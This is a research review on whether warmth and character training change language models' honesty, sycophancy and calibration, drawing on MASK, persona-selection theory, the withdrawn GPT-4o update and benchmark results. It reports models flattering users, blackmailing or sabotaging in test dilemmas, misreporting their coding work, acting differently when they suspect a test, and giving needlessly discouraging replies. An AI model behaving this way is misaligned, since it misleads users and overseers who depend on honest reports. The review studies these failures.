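Shi and colleagues ran a 125-example version of the MASK test of belief honesty, which compares what a model says under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. In one example, the model is asked to write a persuasive article claiming that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. The table shows the honesty score before training and after each kind of training. Higher scores are better.

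| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 31% | 68% |
| Conversations, untoned | 34% | 63% | 42% |
| Conversations, warm | 42% | 65% | 57% |
| Conversations, adaptive | 70% | 68% | 72% |
| Test-like questions, warm | 27% | 22% | 55% |
| Test-like questions, adaptive | 42% | 51% | 62% |

After warm training on the test-like questions, honesty fell in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points, while most of their accuracy scores held. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the drop in honesty. We would expect this pattern if warmth training leaves a model's knowledge intact but makes it more likely to contradict its own neutral answers.

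Without an untoned control, though, the fall can't be attributed to warmth. Untoned training on the conversations shifted the same score by −16, +32 and −26 points, so fine-tuning can move it far in either direction without a change of tone. On the conversation data, the warm models were more honest than the untoned ones in all three cases, by 8, 2 and 15 points.

The adaptive models were trained on the same prompts as the warm models, so comparing the two partly controls for the test-like questions. The warm models scored 15, 29 and 7 points lower. But about 15% of the adaptive models' training answers were firm replies, most of them written to correct mistaken users. The adaptive models may have done better because their training included examples of disagreement, and training on warm but equally frank answers might have worked just as well.

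With 125 examples, two scores also need to differ by roughly 12 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Llama's 23-point drop is well above that threshold, DeepSeek's is barely above it, and Qwen's is below it. The team trained each version of each model only once, and another training run could give different results.

The models trained to adapt their tone were the most honest on the conversation data, but all three rated lower for empathy than before training. On the test-like questions, adaptive training raised how often Llama resisted the user's opinion from 3.7% to 9.6%, so it still agreed more than 90% of the time.

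The warm prompt from the first study had opposite effects on honesty in two models, raising GPT-4o mini's MASK score from 12% to 44% and lowering Llama's from 50% to 38%. A prompt that asked for accuracy first and warmth second raised the scores to 66% for GPT-4o mini and 85% for Llama.

The team also made one preliminary attempt to train for empathy with reinforcement learning, which is closer to how companies shape their assistants. An AI judge rewarded replies from Qwen2.5 7B mainly for empathy and, to a lesser extent, for general quality. After 500 steps, the model's counselling rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its MASK score fell from 26% to 20% and its TriviaQA score from 35% to 29%. Its mathematics and TruthfulQA scores didn't change. The drop on MASK is seven or eight examples, and the team didn't run a comparison with a reward unrelated to empathy. At most, this suggests that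 rewarding empathy may have similar side effects to training on warm examples.

### Factual questions from emotional users

Shi and colleagues built a test called EMOFACT to see whether emotional messages make models less accurate. They took 1,664 questions from their other tests and created 13,312 emotional versions by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after the question. One version, a problem about average typing speed, ends with the user saying they are "drowning in despair". The team gave these versions to Llama and DeepSeek before and after training the models on questions like those in the tests.

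Emotional messages didn't reduce accuracy more after warm training. On the four tests of factual and medical knowledge, adding an emotion lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points in the original models and 2.5 in the warm models. The original Llama had the largest drop, from 43% to 29% on medical reasoning, where it sometimes directed users to crisis support instead of answering. The warm Llama dropped by only 4 points.

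These results seem to conflict with the finding that sadness widened the gap between warm and original models. But the warm models in EMOFACT had gained much less warmth, and the test didn't combine an emotion with a false belief about a fact, the combination that produced the largest gap in the first study. Sadness also didn't widen the gap for two of the five models in that study, so the effect may depend on the model as well as the test.

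Emotional messages raised the MASK score in all six models, by 5 to 24 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion makes models respond more carefully. A simpler possibility is that the models became more evasive. The original MASK scoring doesn't count an evasive reply as a lie. If the team scored evasion the same way, a model that comforted a distressed user instead of writing the article claiming the moon landing was faked would score as honest without telling the user anything true about the landing.

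### Other evidence

A third study of empathetic fine-tuning, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), found that MMLU scores fell modestly in all four models it tested, and describes this as consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' results. The results match only partly, because most of the warm models in the *Nature* study kept their MMLU scores. A general loss of knowledge fits the forgetting explanation at least as well as the warmth explanation. The study also found that generic warmth training made models less safe, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in how often models refused harmful requests.

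*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) examines the link between warmth and sycophancy by steering a model, which means adding a pattern associated with a trait to its internal activations as it writes. Steering the model away from sycophancy also made it less warm, even when the researchers steered it toward warmth at the same time, using a warmth pattern from which they had removed the overlap with sycophancy. This suggests that the two traits are hard to separate in that model. It doesn't show that warmth makes a model forget facts or get them wrong when the user has expressed no opinion.

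### The experiment that would settle it

Ibrahim et al. and Shi et al. counted errors but didn't record how sure the models were, so their results can't show whether warmth makes a model overconfident.

The scoring in the first study also did not account for how tentative a reply sounded. In one reply that Ibrahim and colleagues reproduce, a warm model tells a user that his wife's symptoms could point to bipolar disorder and adds that only a doctor can make that call, but the score depends only on the diagnosis.

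A decisive experiment would compare the effects of neutral and warm answers in two kinds of training data, the shared conversations and the test-like questions. One model would rewrite every answer in both tones, keeping the facts the same and the length similar. Researchers would then train small and large models on each of the four resulting datasets, with equal amounts of data and several runs per dataset.

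They would also need people to confirm that the warm models had become equally warm on both kinds of data. The automatic score from the first study isn't enough, because it matched human judgements of empathy on only 31% of pairs when Shi and colleagues tested it.

The difference in accuracy between the neutral model and the model before fine-tuning would measure the damage from fine-tuning, and the difference between the warm and neutral models would measure the effect of warmth. If Ibrahim and colleagues are right, the neutral models should stay close to their original accuracy, and the warm models should be less accurate than the neutral ones on both kinds of data. If Shi and colleagues are right, both warm and neutral models should lose accuracy on the conversations and stay close to their original accuracy on the test-like questions.

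The tests should include free-text questions that express sadness and false beliefs, and MASK with refusals counted separately. Asking each model to state its confidence and recording "I don't know" answers would take little extra work and would test candour as well as accuracy.

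## Does character training change what a model says about itself?

Character training changes how a model describes itself, and the new manner often persists when the model is told to stop playing a role. It is less clear whether the training makes the model less accurate about its limitations, because researchers have mostly tested whether the traits last and have rarely compared what a model says about its abilities with what it can do. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how models rate their own answers and on how training one trait changes others.

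### Training on self-descriptions

Maiya and colleagues' open method uses DPO to teach a model a persona, then supervised fine-tuning on what the model has written about itself in character. The second step is the most relevant to candour. In response to one prompt, the model writes a long Wikipedia-style biography of itself, covering its character, beliefs and values. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with a nonchalant persona wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", which it had made up to suit the character. It also listed "eight guiding principles" that restated its written traits. The method as described has no step that checks these biographies against the facts, so a model can learn invented details about itself.

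Maiya and colleagues measured character through the models' behaviour, because earlier studies had found that models' self-reports are a poor guide to how they behave. They gave each model a choice of two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. A second model then guessed the choice from the reply. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the "loving" persona, so the models had come to prefer similar traits.

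The team also told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. A classifier could still identify the trained personas, on average more reliably than personas set by a system prompt. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model wrote the next one. For Llama, the classifier's score (out of 1) was 0.79 after DPO alone and 0.95 after DPO plus training on the model's self-descriptions. *EigenBench* (2025), which measures models' values, provided an outside check on the loving version of Llama and also supports the training method.

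None of these tests compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, but the team did run five general benchmarks on three of the personas. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with the "flourishing" persona, which is meant to be candid and tell hard truths. Both drops are about four times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The team, however, concluded that only the malicious persona notably reduced ability.

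Warmth is an unlikely explanation too, because the candid persona did about as badly and the loving versions of Llama and Gemma did not show the same loss. Qwen's score on a different test rose by more than 10 points with both personas, so the training may have changed how it handles certain test formats. The benchmarks did not cover the two personas most relevant to self-assessment, the "remorseful" one that plays down its skills and the "impulsive" one that jumps to conclusions.

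### Training as the choice of a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why training one trait might change others. A base model has to learn how different people think and write in order to predict their text. Post-training then narrows down which character the assistant is. The researchers expect training on an example reply to make the assistant more like the sort of person who would write it.

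This could explain some odd results. Models trained to write insecure code that users didn't request also start to express a wish to harm people. A model trained to use archaic bird names stated that the United States had 38 states, as if it were the 19th century.

It could also explain some false statements that models make about themselves. OpenAI's o3 has sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. In another case that Marks and colleagues describe, a Claude model running a vending business offered to deliver a customer's order itself, wearing a blazer and tie. A human could say these things truthfully, so a model that imitates human characters may say them too, even if no one rewarded it for sounding capable.

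Marks and colleagues also discuss a stronger version of the idea, in which fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating about who is speaking. If *c* is a character, *x* a prompt and *y* the example reply, the updated probability of the character is:

$$P(c\mid x,y)=\frac{P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\,P(y\mid x,c')}$$

Suppose the assistant is equally likely to be a flatterer or a frank nurse, and the flatterer is twice as likely as the nurse to write a reply that only comforts the user. One such reply raises the odds that the assistant is a flatterer from 1:1 to 2:1. Five raise them to 32:1, a probability of 97%. Suppose also that the nurse is four times as likely as the flatterer to write a reply that both comforts the user and corrects a dangerous mistake. One such reply cancels out two that only comfort.

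Real training is less clear-cut than this example, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't fully support the strong version. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. But the example shows why the effect of warm training data could depend on how often the warm replies disagree with the user.

### Three characters and what to expect from them

The persona selection model makes no explicit prediction about calibration, but it implies that a warm character should behave like the warm people whom the training examples resemble. Close friends often take each other's side and soften bad news, so a model trained to sound like a close friend may agree too readily, especially with someone who is upset. There is no obvious reason to expect the same training to make the model more confident about facts such as the capital of Australia.

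A model trained to have a self-assured character will probably express high confidence on every subject, including ones the training never covered. People who write very confidently also tend not to dwell on their mistakes, so the model may be slower to admit an error.

A model playing a candid expert should express doubt where human experts do, for example about the date of an obscure battle. Playing that character may not help with limitations that human experts don't have. Models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry", which almost any expert could count correctly, so human writing gives the model little reason to add a warning. Marks and colleagues note that a model can play a character only as well as its abilities allow. The model may copy an expert's hedges without knowing which of its own answers are wrong.

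A different explanation for the same behaviour is that training makes an answer more likely when it earns a higher reward than the alternatives, regardless of what sort of person would give it. The table compares the direct effects we would expect under each explanation.

| Training | If training selects a character | If rewards drive the change |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on comforting replies | More agreement and softer bad news | No effect, since nothing is rewarded |
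| The same bonus for warmth whichever answer the model gives | Could still favour an agreeable character | No change in which answer the model prefers |
| Points for correct answers, with no credit for tone | Little change in how sure the model sounds | Higher token confidence |
| SFT on self-descriptions as a candid expert | More doubt expressed in other answers | No effect, since nothing is rewarded |

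The evidence so far favours different explanations in different cases. Tülu 3's confident errors kept rising when a program rewarded only verifiable answers, which fits the reward explanation. The warmth experiments used SFT without rewards, so their results fit a change of character better, although forgetting could also explain some of the lost accuracy. Both processes may affect commercial assistants, since developers use both kinds of training.

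### Models trust an answer more when it is their own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the post-trained versions of their six open models tended to stand by answers presented as their own, as people usually do. The researchers put the same answer to a multiple-choice question either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message, and then asked how confident the model was that the answer was right.

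They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was right, a stated percentage, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to a number. The table shows how much confidence and expected calibration error (ECE) rose when the answer appeared as the model's own.

| Measure | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
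|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | +15.8 points | +0.098 | +7.6 points | +0.077 |
| Percentage | +18.1 points | +0.179 | +11.2 points | +0.087 |
| Phrase | +26.8 points | +0.261 | +22.2 points | +0.113 |

The researchers put these answers in the assistant's turn themselves instead of letting the models choose. They used all four options, one at a time, so three of every four answers were wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it.

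The size of the effect varies widely. For percentages, it was 35.4 points in Qwen3 30B and only 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B. The experiment doesn't show which part of post-training causes the effect, because it did not compare models before and after each stage.

The researchers argue that sycophancy can't be the main influence here, since a sycophantic model would trust the user's answer more. But this is a weak test, because the user's message presented "a multiple-choice question (with answer)" and never said that the user believed the answer. For percentages, the request also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so part of the effect may come from the wording rather than from whose turn the answer appears in.

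The proposed fix, which needs no new training, is to show the model its own answer in a user's message before asking for its confidence. Subtracting the differences in the table from the average errors in chat format gives an ECE of about 0.43 for percentages, down from 0.61 and close to the base models' 0.39. For phrases, it gives about 0.24, down from 0.50 and better than the base models' 0.34.

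Part of this improvement comes from the test, because three-quarters of the options are wrong and almost anything that lowers a model's confidence will reduce the error. The models also remained overconfident after the fix. Their confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged 135% to 243%, depending on the measure, compared with 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as their own.

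The fix also helped on questions without listed options, where it reduced ECE by an average of 0.063 to 0.181. It could help a developer whose software decides which answers a person should check, but it doesn't help someone reading an ordinary chat, because the model's first reply sounds as sure as before.

### When one trait brings others

If traits come in bundles, giving a model a personality should change how well it judges its own answers. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, tested this with prompts instead of training. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to rate how relevant a document was to a web search and to give their confidence from 0 to 100. Each prompt set one of the "Big Five" personality traits to high or low, giving ten personalities to compare with the model's default.

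Some results match human psychology. People high in neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, often underrate themselves. Models playing highly neurotic characters were less overconfident when wrong, but also less confident when right.

More surprisingly, models told to be highly conscientious were confident in their correct ratings but didn't lower their confidence enough when they were wrong. Those told to be low in conscientiousness balanced the two best overall. On this task, describing the model as careful and responsible, as a developer who wants a candid expert might, would have made its confidence less useful.

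Low agreeableness most consistently brought the ratings closer to those of human assessors. In one test with DeepSeek-V3, agreement rose from 0.275 to 0.308 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreeableness includes trust, empathy and cooperation, so this supports the idea that a less warm character judges better, but only weakly, because the gain is small and rating documents is a narrow task that rewards being critical.

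Traits also appear linked when researchers change a model's internal activations. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3 8B and a Mistral 8B model towards one of the Big Five traits consistently changed others. This happened even after the researchers had removed the mathematical overlap between the steering patterns.

Training can also change traits that are not mentioned in the training data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They then gave the model 50 neutral questions and checked its activations for patterns associated with eight traits. The patterns for overconfidence, dishonesty and machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) increased the most, and they increased further as the training answers became more wrong.

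The persona selection model would predict this, since people who state obvious falsehoods tend to be dishonest or too sure of themselves. But the researchers inferred "overconfidence" from activations and did not compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. The same three patterns also appeared when the original model processed the false training answers, so they may partly reflect how false the text is.

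The trained model stated the wrong answers when it wrote freely, but still gave the right ones higher probability in multiple-choice questions. This resembles a failure of belief honesty, except that the pressure came from training instead of a prompt. The model also gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions. With mathematical errors, the share of such answers rose from 4% for the mildest errors to more than 60% for the worst.

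In a further test with 12 false claims about recent events, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared two kinds of training data. One came from instructions to assert the claim and never admit it was false. The other described a coherent world in which the claim was true. The second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims, and the model generally came to represent those claims as true. The researchers conclude that much of the harm comes from teaching a model to assert something it still represents as false.

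Marks and colleagues make a related argument about how models describe their own limits. If a developer wants an assistant to keep its system prompt secret, the assistant could say that it doesn't know what the prompt is or that it can't share it. The first reply is untrue, and Marks and colleagues expect training on it to select a character that is more willing to lie. By the same reasoning, training a model to sound certain when its internal signals point to an error could make it less honest elsewhere. The experiments with false facts make this plausible, but they didn't test statements about the model itself.

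### How far a trained character carries over

A candid character is useful only if the model stays candid in situations outside its training data. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers tested whether ethical behaviour extends to new situations in this way. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

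Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, in which the assistant always behaved well, cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also reasoned about the assistant's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A dataset a tenth of the size worked at least as well, even though in its conversations the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Only the model trained on advice also did better on a broader test of alignment.

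These results suggest that a character carries over better when the examples explain why it acts as it does. Training for candour might then mean showing an assistant explain why it doubts an answer, instead of teaching it a stock phrase. But Kutasov and colleagues measured ethical misconduct, and learning not to blackmail people doesn't necessarily teach a model to recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

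After training models on documents about Claude's constitution, the researchers asked them questions in two forms, "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". The answers differed, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore learn how its developer describes its character without fully adopting that character as its own.

The researchers also turned the same documents into conversations in which the assistant answered questions about its values. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a conversation full of new facts can teach a model that the assistant invents things when asked about itself. If so, Maiya and colleagues' method could carry the same risk, because the model also writes its self-descriptions in conversations.

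Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' inner workings to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers checking a model's account of itself will therefore learn less from its written reasoning and will need to look at its activations or test its work.

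The effect of character training also depends on the starting model. *Context Awareness*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned each of the 11 open personas on harmful data. In Qwen 2.5 7B, every persona made the model less likely to give severely misaligned answers afterwards than a model with no character training. Most personas also helped in Llama 3.1 8B, but the sarcastic one made the problem much worse. A character description that makes one model more candid may therefore not do the same for another.

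### Testing character and calibration together

None of the character training experiments described here measured calibration. Sahoo trained a model to use confident wording, and Leng and colleagues used reward models that favoured high confidence scores. Both measured calibration, but neither gave the model a broader character. Kutasov and colleagues took some of their training replies from a model told to be "forthright about areas where you lack certainty", but they measured the effect on misconduct, not whether the doubts were accurate.

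Researchers could begin with the models that Maiya and colleagues have released, which cover 11 personas in each of three model families. They could ask each version and the original the same factual questions, and record accuracy, token confidence and stated confidence. If the remorseful version got as many answers right as the original but stated 40% confidence instead of 80%, character training would have changed what the model says about its ability without changing the ability. The poetic version would be a useful control, because DPO can make a model overconfident whatever character it is used to train.

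A fuller experiment would train four new characters, each pairing a warm or reserved manner with a self-assured or candid attitude. Each model would answer questions and also predict its score on a test before taking it. Researchers would also insert a wrong answer as the model's own earlier turn and ask it to check the work. They could then present the same answer as the user's and compare the two responses. A self-assured character should widen the gap that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, and a candid one should narrow it.

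To separate the effect of character from that of rewards, one group of models would train only on self-descriptions that contain no factual questions. If their calibration on trivia changed in line with their character, that would support the persona selection model, since no reward or preference would have favoured one trivia answer over another. If calibration got worse only after DPO, and by the same amount for every character, the training method would be the more likely cause.

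## What do commercial assistants show?

The clearest commercial case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a training reward based on users' ratings. Later experiments found that people prefer assistants that take their side. Neither result shows that a warm tone makes an assistant less honest, because companies change many parts of training at once and publish little about the effect of each.

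### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had wanted to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and had put too much weight on short-term feedback. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

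OpenAI trains its assistants with several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and added fresher data.

OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while a signal based on users' ratings scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If its weight drops to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points, even though both signals give the same scores as before.

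Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish how much each change contributed.

### Why the tests missed it

The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discourages sycophancy. The company launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

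The live comparison was a poor way to detect a model that had learned to please people at the expense of accuracy. Training had rewarded replies that users liked, and the comparison measured whether users liked the replies, so such a model would do well on both.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. It changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

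OpenAI's withdrawn model is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a commercial assistant more sycophantic. It is much weaker evidence about errors or calibration, because OpenAI published no measurements of either for that model. The model may have become more sycophantic without losing any knowledge.

### Later changes to ChatGPT's personality

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a release. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also planned to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

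OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety report released with the model in August 2025, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. Some users found GPT-5 too formal, and about a week after the launch OpenAI made it warmer and announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Testing a model before and after making it warmer is close to the comparison this question needs, but OpenAI gave no scores with the announcement. In November 2025 it made GPT-5.1 warmer by default, but the same release also changed how the model reasons and follows instructions.

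### People prefer the flattering model

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers endorse what users have done or plan to do, which is broader than agreeing with a false fact. In one case described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up and criticised the park.

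The researchers used three sets of messages and counted how often a reply endorsed the user's action, out of all replies that clearly endorsed or rejected it.

| Messages | Number | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for everyday advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% higher than people |
| Reddit posts whose author other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | not given | 47% |

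Cheng and colleagues summarize this as models affirming users 49% more often than people do. The figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, since a percentage increase can't be calculated from the 0% in the second row. If so, models endorsed the user in about 87% of their clear verdicts on everyday advice.

Two details of the method limit how far the numbers generalize. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose posts that the community had condemned. The typical model also gave a clear verdict in only about 885 of the 3,027 advice cases (29%), so the figures don't describe most of the models' replies.

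In three experiments with 2,405 people, the team then compared replies that took the user's side with replies that didn't. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version were afterwards 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people only imagined themselves in a dispute.

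Participants still rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

One of the experiments separated the effects of flattery and warmth. The 804 participants read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. People responded to being told that they were right, but style had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Style also had no overall effect on their ratings of the reply, although flattery increased trust in the model's integrity by less when the style was warm.

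These results suggest that a company could keep a friendly tone without the flattery, and that any loss of approval would come from dropping the flattery. But the results are about readers, so they don't show that a company can train for warmth without also getting flattery, which depends on how the model learns.

### The commercial pressure

Users' preferences can shape a model in two ways. A company can use ratings as a training reward, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or it can try several versions on its users and release the one they like best. The second can favour a flattering model even if no reward is based on users' opinions. Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces are therefore unlikely to fix the problem, and propose that regulators require behavioural audits before a model is released.

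The GPT-4o case complicates that argument, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Obvious flattery can damage a product, but milder flattery is harder for users to object to because they may not recognise it. Participants in the study often described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest. The study also measured what people said after a single session. A company selling subscriptions wants users to stay for months, and it is an open question whether they would stay with a flattering assistant that long, including after some of its advice had gone badly.

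Business customers and published rankings, however, give developers a reason to make assistants honest about their limitations. Several tests that penalise wrong answers now cover the leading models, and an assistant that invents facts scores badly on them.

### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 and OpenAI's Model Spec both allow assistants to be warm, but not to say false things for the sake of warmth.

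OpenAI ranks a confident wrong answer below every other reply, and Anthropic treats expressing uncertainty as part of honesty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company assesses whether the model asserts only what it believes, expresses appropriate uncertainty instead of guessing, and avoids creating false impressions.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be open about what it did and didn't do, and to take responsibility for its mistakes without berating itself. OpenAI likewise wants its assistants to point out possible faults in their work. The companies differ mainly in how they give this guidance. OpenAI relies heavily on sample replies marked as good or bad, while Anthropic explains its reasons and describes the character it wants Claude to have.

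Such rules are weak evidence of how a model behaves. When OpenAI trained the flattering version of GPT-4o, it was already rewarding the model for following the Model Spec, among other things.

### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

The most useful independent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. If a model gets *R* of *N* questions right and *W* wrong, the two main measures are:

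$$\text{Index}=100\times\frac{R-W}{N},\qquad \text{Hallucination rate}=\frac{W}{N-R}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model loses no points for declining to answer. The hallucination rate is the number of questions the model answered wrongly divided by the number it answered wrongly, answered only in part, or declined to answer.

Shortly before Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the three highest index scores and the three highest accuracy scores. The other columns of the table follow from those figures. Some values are limits rather than exact figures, because Gemini 4 Carbon and this version of Opus 5.5 were not among the three most accurate entries, so their accuracy was at most 66%.

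| Model | Index | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | at most 66% | at most 12% | at least 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers but ranked third. In the 32 cases where it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 22 times (about 69%), compared with a rate of at most about 35% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Of the full answers users would see, 76% of Fable 5.1's were right, compared with at least 85% of Gemini's.

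Anthropic's own tests point to the same conclusion. Its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September reports results for Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. It was also less honest under pressure.

A year earlier, when it introduced the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were wrong almost as often as they were right. Anthropic's models led because they hallucinated least, while OpenAI's and xAI's models owed their scores to higher accuracy. By late 2026, a Claude model had the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate. The benchmark has had a new version since its introduction, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the change in leaders suggests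 that readiness to say "I don't know" depends on each round of training and is not a fixed trait of a company's models.

The newest models are more accurate still. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on these questions and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Those rankings count only right answers, so a model can lead on accuracy and also guess freely, as Fable 5.1 did.

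These figures don't measure calibration, because the test records whether a model answered, not how sure it was. Under the index's scoring, answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. A model could therefore decide perfectly when to answer and still present a 55% guess and a near-certainty in the same assured tone. Developers rarely publish the calibration results needed to check for this.

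After teams of experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on biology research problems, Anthropic concluded that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). It tended to overrate the originality of small variations on existing work, a fault that a quiz with known answers would not reveal.

### Reports of completed work

Anthropic has also tested whether its models describe their own coding work honestly. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of the June system card, reports that 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. The two models belong to different product lines and differ greatly in ability, so the drop can't be credited to honesty training alone. A more capable model finishes more of its tasks and so has fewer failures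 to misreport.

The same system card contains less favorable evidence from everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a blog post about the card, describes six recurring kinds of failure that Anthropic identified from 886 sessions inside the company. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. These patterns don't measure how often the model fails, so they don't contradict the 4.6%. But they come from long, open-ended work, where users are least able to check the model's reports, and a low score on a fixed test gives limited assurance about such work.

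Another problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company doesn't estimate how this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. If a model reports its mistakes more carefully when it suspects a test, its published honesty scores will be too high.

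An assistant that flatters less can become needlessly discouraging. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less prone to hallucination and sycophancy than Sonnet 4.6, but qualified this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses. A sycophancy score that counts only excessive agreement would not detect this problem.

### Why these cases can't isolate warmth

A new release usually changes the training data, the rewards and the model's abilities together. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces better coding, reasoning and vision, and says testers found the models' communication clearer. If Fable 5.2 admits more mistakes than Fable 5.1, any of these changes could be the reason. Comparing models from different companies, such as Gemini and Claude, is even harder because an outsider can hold almost nothing about their training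 constant.

The old GPT-4o and the model it replaced on its return differed in their rewards, memory and data, so even this apparent natural experiment can't isolate the effect of warmth. Controlled studies of warmth training avoid this problem, but their training was far simpler than a commercial assistant's.

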